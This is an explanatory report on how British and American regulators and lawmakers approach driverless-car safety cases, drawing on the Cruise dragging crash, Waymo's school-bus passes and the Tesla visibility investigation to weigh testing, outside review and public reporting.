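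Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall. These principles will guide the decision to authorize a vehicle and later checks on it. The Act itself doesn't specify sensors, test miles or the form of the safety argument. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

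Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds safety information. The penalties are heavier if somebody is then killed or seriously injured.

### American rules and bills

American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to tell whether its car complies. A braking test meets that requirement much more easily than a safety case, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

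NHTSA is therefore working on tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, and a way to measure each, before President Trump's term ends. The agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as those for brake pedals and perhaps mirrors.

A competency test could check whether a car stops for a school bus or obeys a police officer. It would be cheap to run and hard to dispute, and it would catch some of the failures described below. But a few dozen passes can't establish that the failure rate is very low, and developers would know what the test covered.

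In July, NHTSA separately asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027.

Two bills in Congress would make a safety case compulsory. One, the BUILD America 250 Act, deals with driverless trucks and would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. Its one provision about sensors would bar the department and recipients of federal funds from buying lidar from "countries of concern", but it sets no requirement for how well lidar has to work.

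The other bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers cars. It would require a safety case that regulators could see, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. But Smart Cities Dive reports that under the January draft, manufacturers would certify the case themselves. The bill would also create a national repository of crash and mileage reports, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. The repository would supply the data the insurance institute lacked to calculate crash rates for most fleets.

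The SELF DRIVE Act has much less support. It advanced in February by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*), and by June the two parties on the responsible House committee had not agreed on it. FutureSearch's *Federal AV legislation signed by January 2027* gives a 1 percent chance that such a law is signed before January 3, 2027.

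For now, the main federal source of evidence is NHTSA's order requiring companies to report certain crashes. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue the order for three years in a streamlined form. The order covers driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars, so the reports also provide evidence about cameras and software operating under human supervision.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and deploy its cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Under rules the DMV proposed in April 2025, a company would also have to submit a safety case and complete 50,000 test miles before moving on to the next permit. Completing those miles without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 17,000 miles.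 That is enough testing to screen out a car that makes dangerous mistakes every week, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the company's cars would cause deaths.

### The Cruise crash and its reporting

In early 2023, Cruise said that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over the cars' first million driverless miles. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled toward the curb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

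Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and was designed to pull over after one. One camera recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her. As in Tempe, a sensor had recorded the necessary data, but the perception software failed to interpret it correctly.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not telling the agency about the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

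Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too. The company recalled 950 cars that November to change what they did after a crash. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

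Under the draft UN rules, a car that has crashed would stay where it is unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Cruise car would not have dragged the woman if it had followed this rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in much of the United States such an agent may be far away, and a car stopped in a fast lane is also a hazard. It might be better to require the car to determine whether anyone is underneath before it moves, which again depends on perception.

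### School buses, closed roads and poor visibility

Waymo's conduct around school buses is the clearest case of a problem that crash rates missed. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Austin's school district then counted 19 illegal passes since the start of its school year. Nobody was hurt, so the passes don't show up in Waymo's good injury record in Austin.

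Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The district said cars had continued to pass buses after the update. It had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off them, and Waymo declined. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Calculating a rate from the 19 passes requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. If they met 1,000, they passed about one in 50, but if they met 20,000, they passed only about one in 1,000. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so a fair comparison needs their rate too. But NHTSA could act without either figure, because the law requires every driver to stop and the failure had an identifiable cause in the software.

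The same kind of evidence led to other action in 2026. According to Claims Journal, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The November recall over closed freeway lanes suggests that the earlier remedy had not dealt with every closure. In July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without touching anyone, and that death would not appear in its crash record.

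The Tesla investigation bears most directly on sensors. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. It had found four reports of crashes after cars using the system entered areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to assess whether the camera-based system could detect poor visibility and respond properly.

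Four crashes are too few to show that cameras alone are less safe than cameras with lidar, and this system requires a driver to supervise it. But the crashes are a reason to ask whether a camera-only car recognizes glare or fog in time to slow down. A car that doesn't could easily still have a low overall crash rate if nearly all its miles were in good visibility.

Regulators would like warnings before crashes happen. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two possible indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance indicator would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time, and the time indicator about 83 percent.

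Those are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose an indicator flags 80 percent of trips that end in a crash and 20 percent of those that don't. If one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one in 25,000 flagged trips will end in one. The indicator would be more useful for detecting changes in a fleet's driving after an update. Neither indicator would have flagged a car passing a stopped school bus on an empty street.

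### Who should check the safety case

American companies and their critics mostly agree that a safety case is worth having, but they disagree about whether anyone outside the company should have to accept it before the car goes on the road.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, argues that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if only the manufacturer judges whether its car is safe enough. It wants NHTSA or independent experts to evaluate the claims, and says that submitting a safety case should not excuse a company from meeting ordinary vehicle standards.

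The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to approve cars in advance, and that no government can yet assess a safety case as thoroughly as the UN draft proposes. The draft sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeals, so a long review could delay the release of a safer car. The Alliance would accept audits of the documents, with NHTSA concentrating on monitoring and enforcement after cars are released.

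Delaying deployment can lead to more injury crashes. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a review held back 10 million miles of similar driving, and each of those miles would have replaced a human-driven one, about 31 more injury crashes would occur. But that calculation uses a record Waymo built up after release. A new company has no such record, and its cars might cause more crashes than they prevent. The case for advance review is therefore strongest for new companies and for established ones that make a large change.

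Money and time can reduce a shortage of expert reviewers. Reviewers could also check a sample of claims instead of all of them, concentrate on claims about perception and on the most severe hazards, and ask for the raw data. Approval authorities in Europe will soon show how well this works under the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group produced guidance for them in November that covers the structure of a safety case.

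The Alliance also doubts that outside reviewers would make the process more objective, since they too rely on judgment. It would accept reviewers from a separate part of the same company, and it asks who would be liable if a reviewer approved a car that later proved unsafe. These concerns are fair, but the Cruise case is a strong reason not to rely only on what a company chooses to report. Officials needed the complete video to understand what the car had done, and a second reviewer inside Cruise would not have given it to them.

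Independence can be harder to arrange when one company develops the driving system and another builds the car. Britain has raised the possibility of approving the driving system separately, which would avoid repeating the assessment for each car model. It warns in its paper that a supplier might then withhold information from the carmaker and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance both object to the "competent and careful human driver" as a benchmark, because the draft does not say how to measure competence or care. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria so that NHTSA can enforce the standard. The Alliance would rather use "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers develop suitable measures, but that is no easier to measure.

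In a Consumer Reports survey, 79 percent of Americans supported a "vision test" showing that driverless cars detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would expose a poor perception system, but it would not show that a system is safe enough, because dangerous misses must be so rare that a short test cannot measure their rate.

### What the public should see

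Companies have two main reasons to keep safety cases confidential. The documents describe designs and tests that competitors could copy, and American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents in lawsuits. The Alliance fears that a company's list of remaining risks would become evidence against it, and wants legal protection for such analyses. Engineers who expect a lawyer to quote every doubt they record may record fewer, which would make the safety case worse.

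That is a reason to protect candid engineering discussions, at least until something goes wrong, but a much weaker reason to withhold results. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven with the system engaged, and for crash reports showing whether the car had left its ODD, whether a relevant part of the system had failed and whether remote staff were involved. None of this would reveal how the software works. A company could likewise publish how many claims an outside reviewer rejected.

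The dispute is also about which government gets the information. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state and local rules that prohibit driverless cars (Eno Center for Transportation, *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*). Supporters of federal rules want to end what the Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) calls a "confusing patchwork" of state regulation. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the bill's claim to federal authority "broad and unnecessary".

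A single national standard would spare companies from making the same argument to many states. But a state, California, suspended Cruise's permits, and a school district in Austin counted the buses that automated cars had passed. Consumer Reports therefore wants federal reporting rules to be a minimum, so that states and cities can still collect the data they need to supervise the cars on their own streets.
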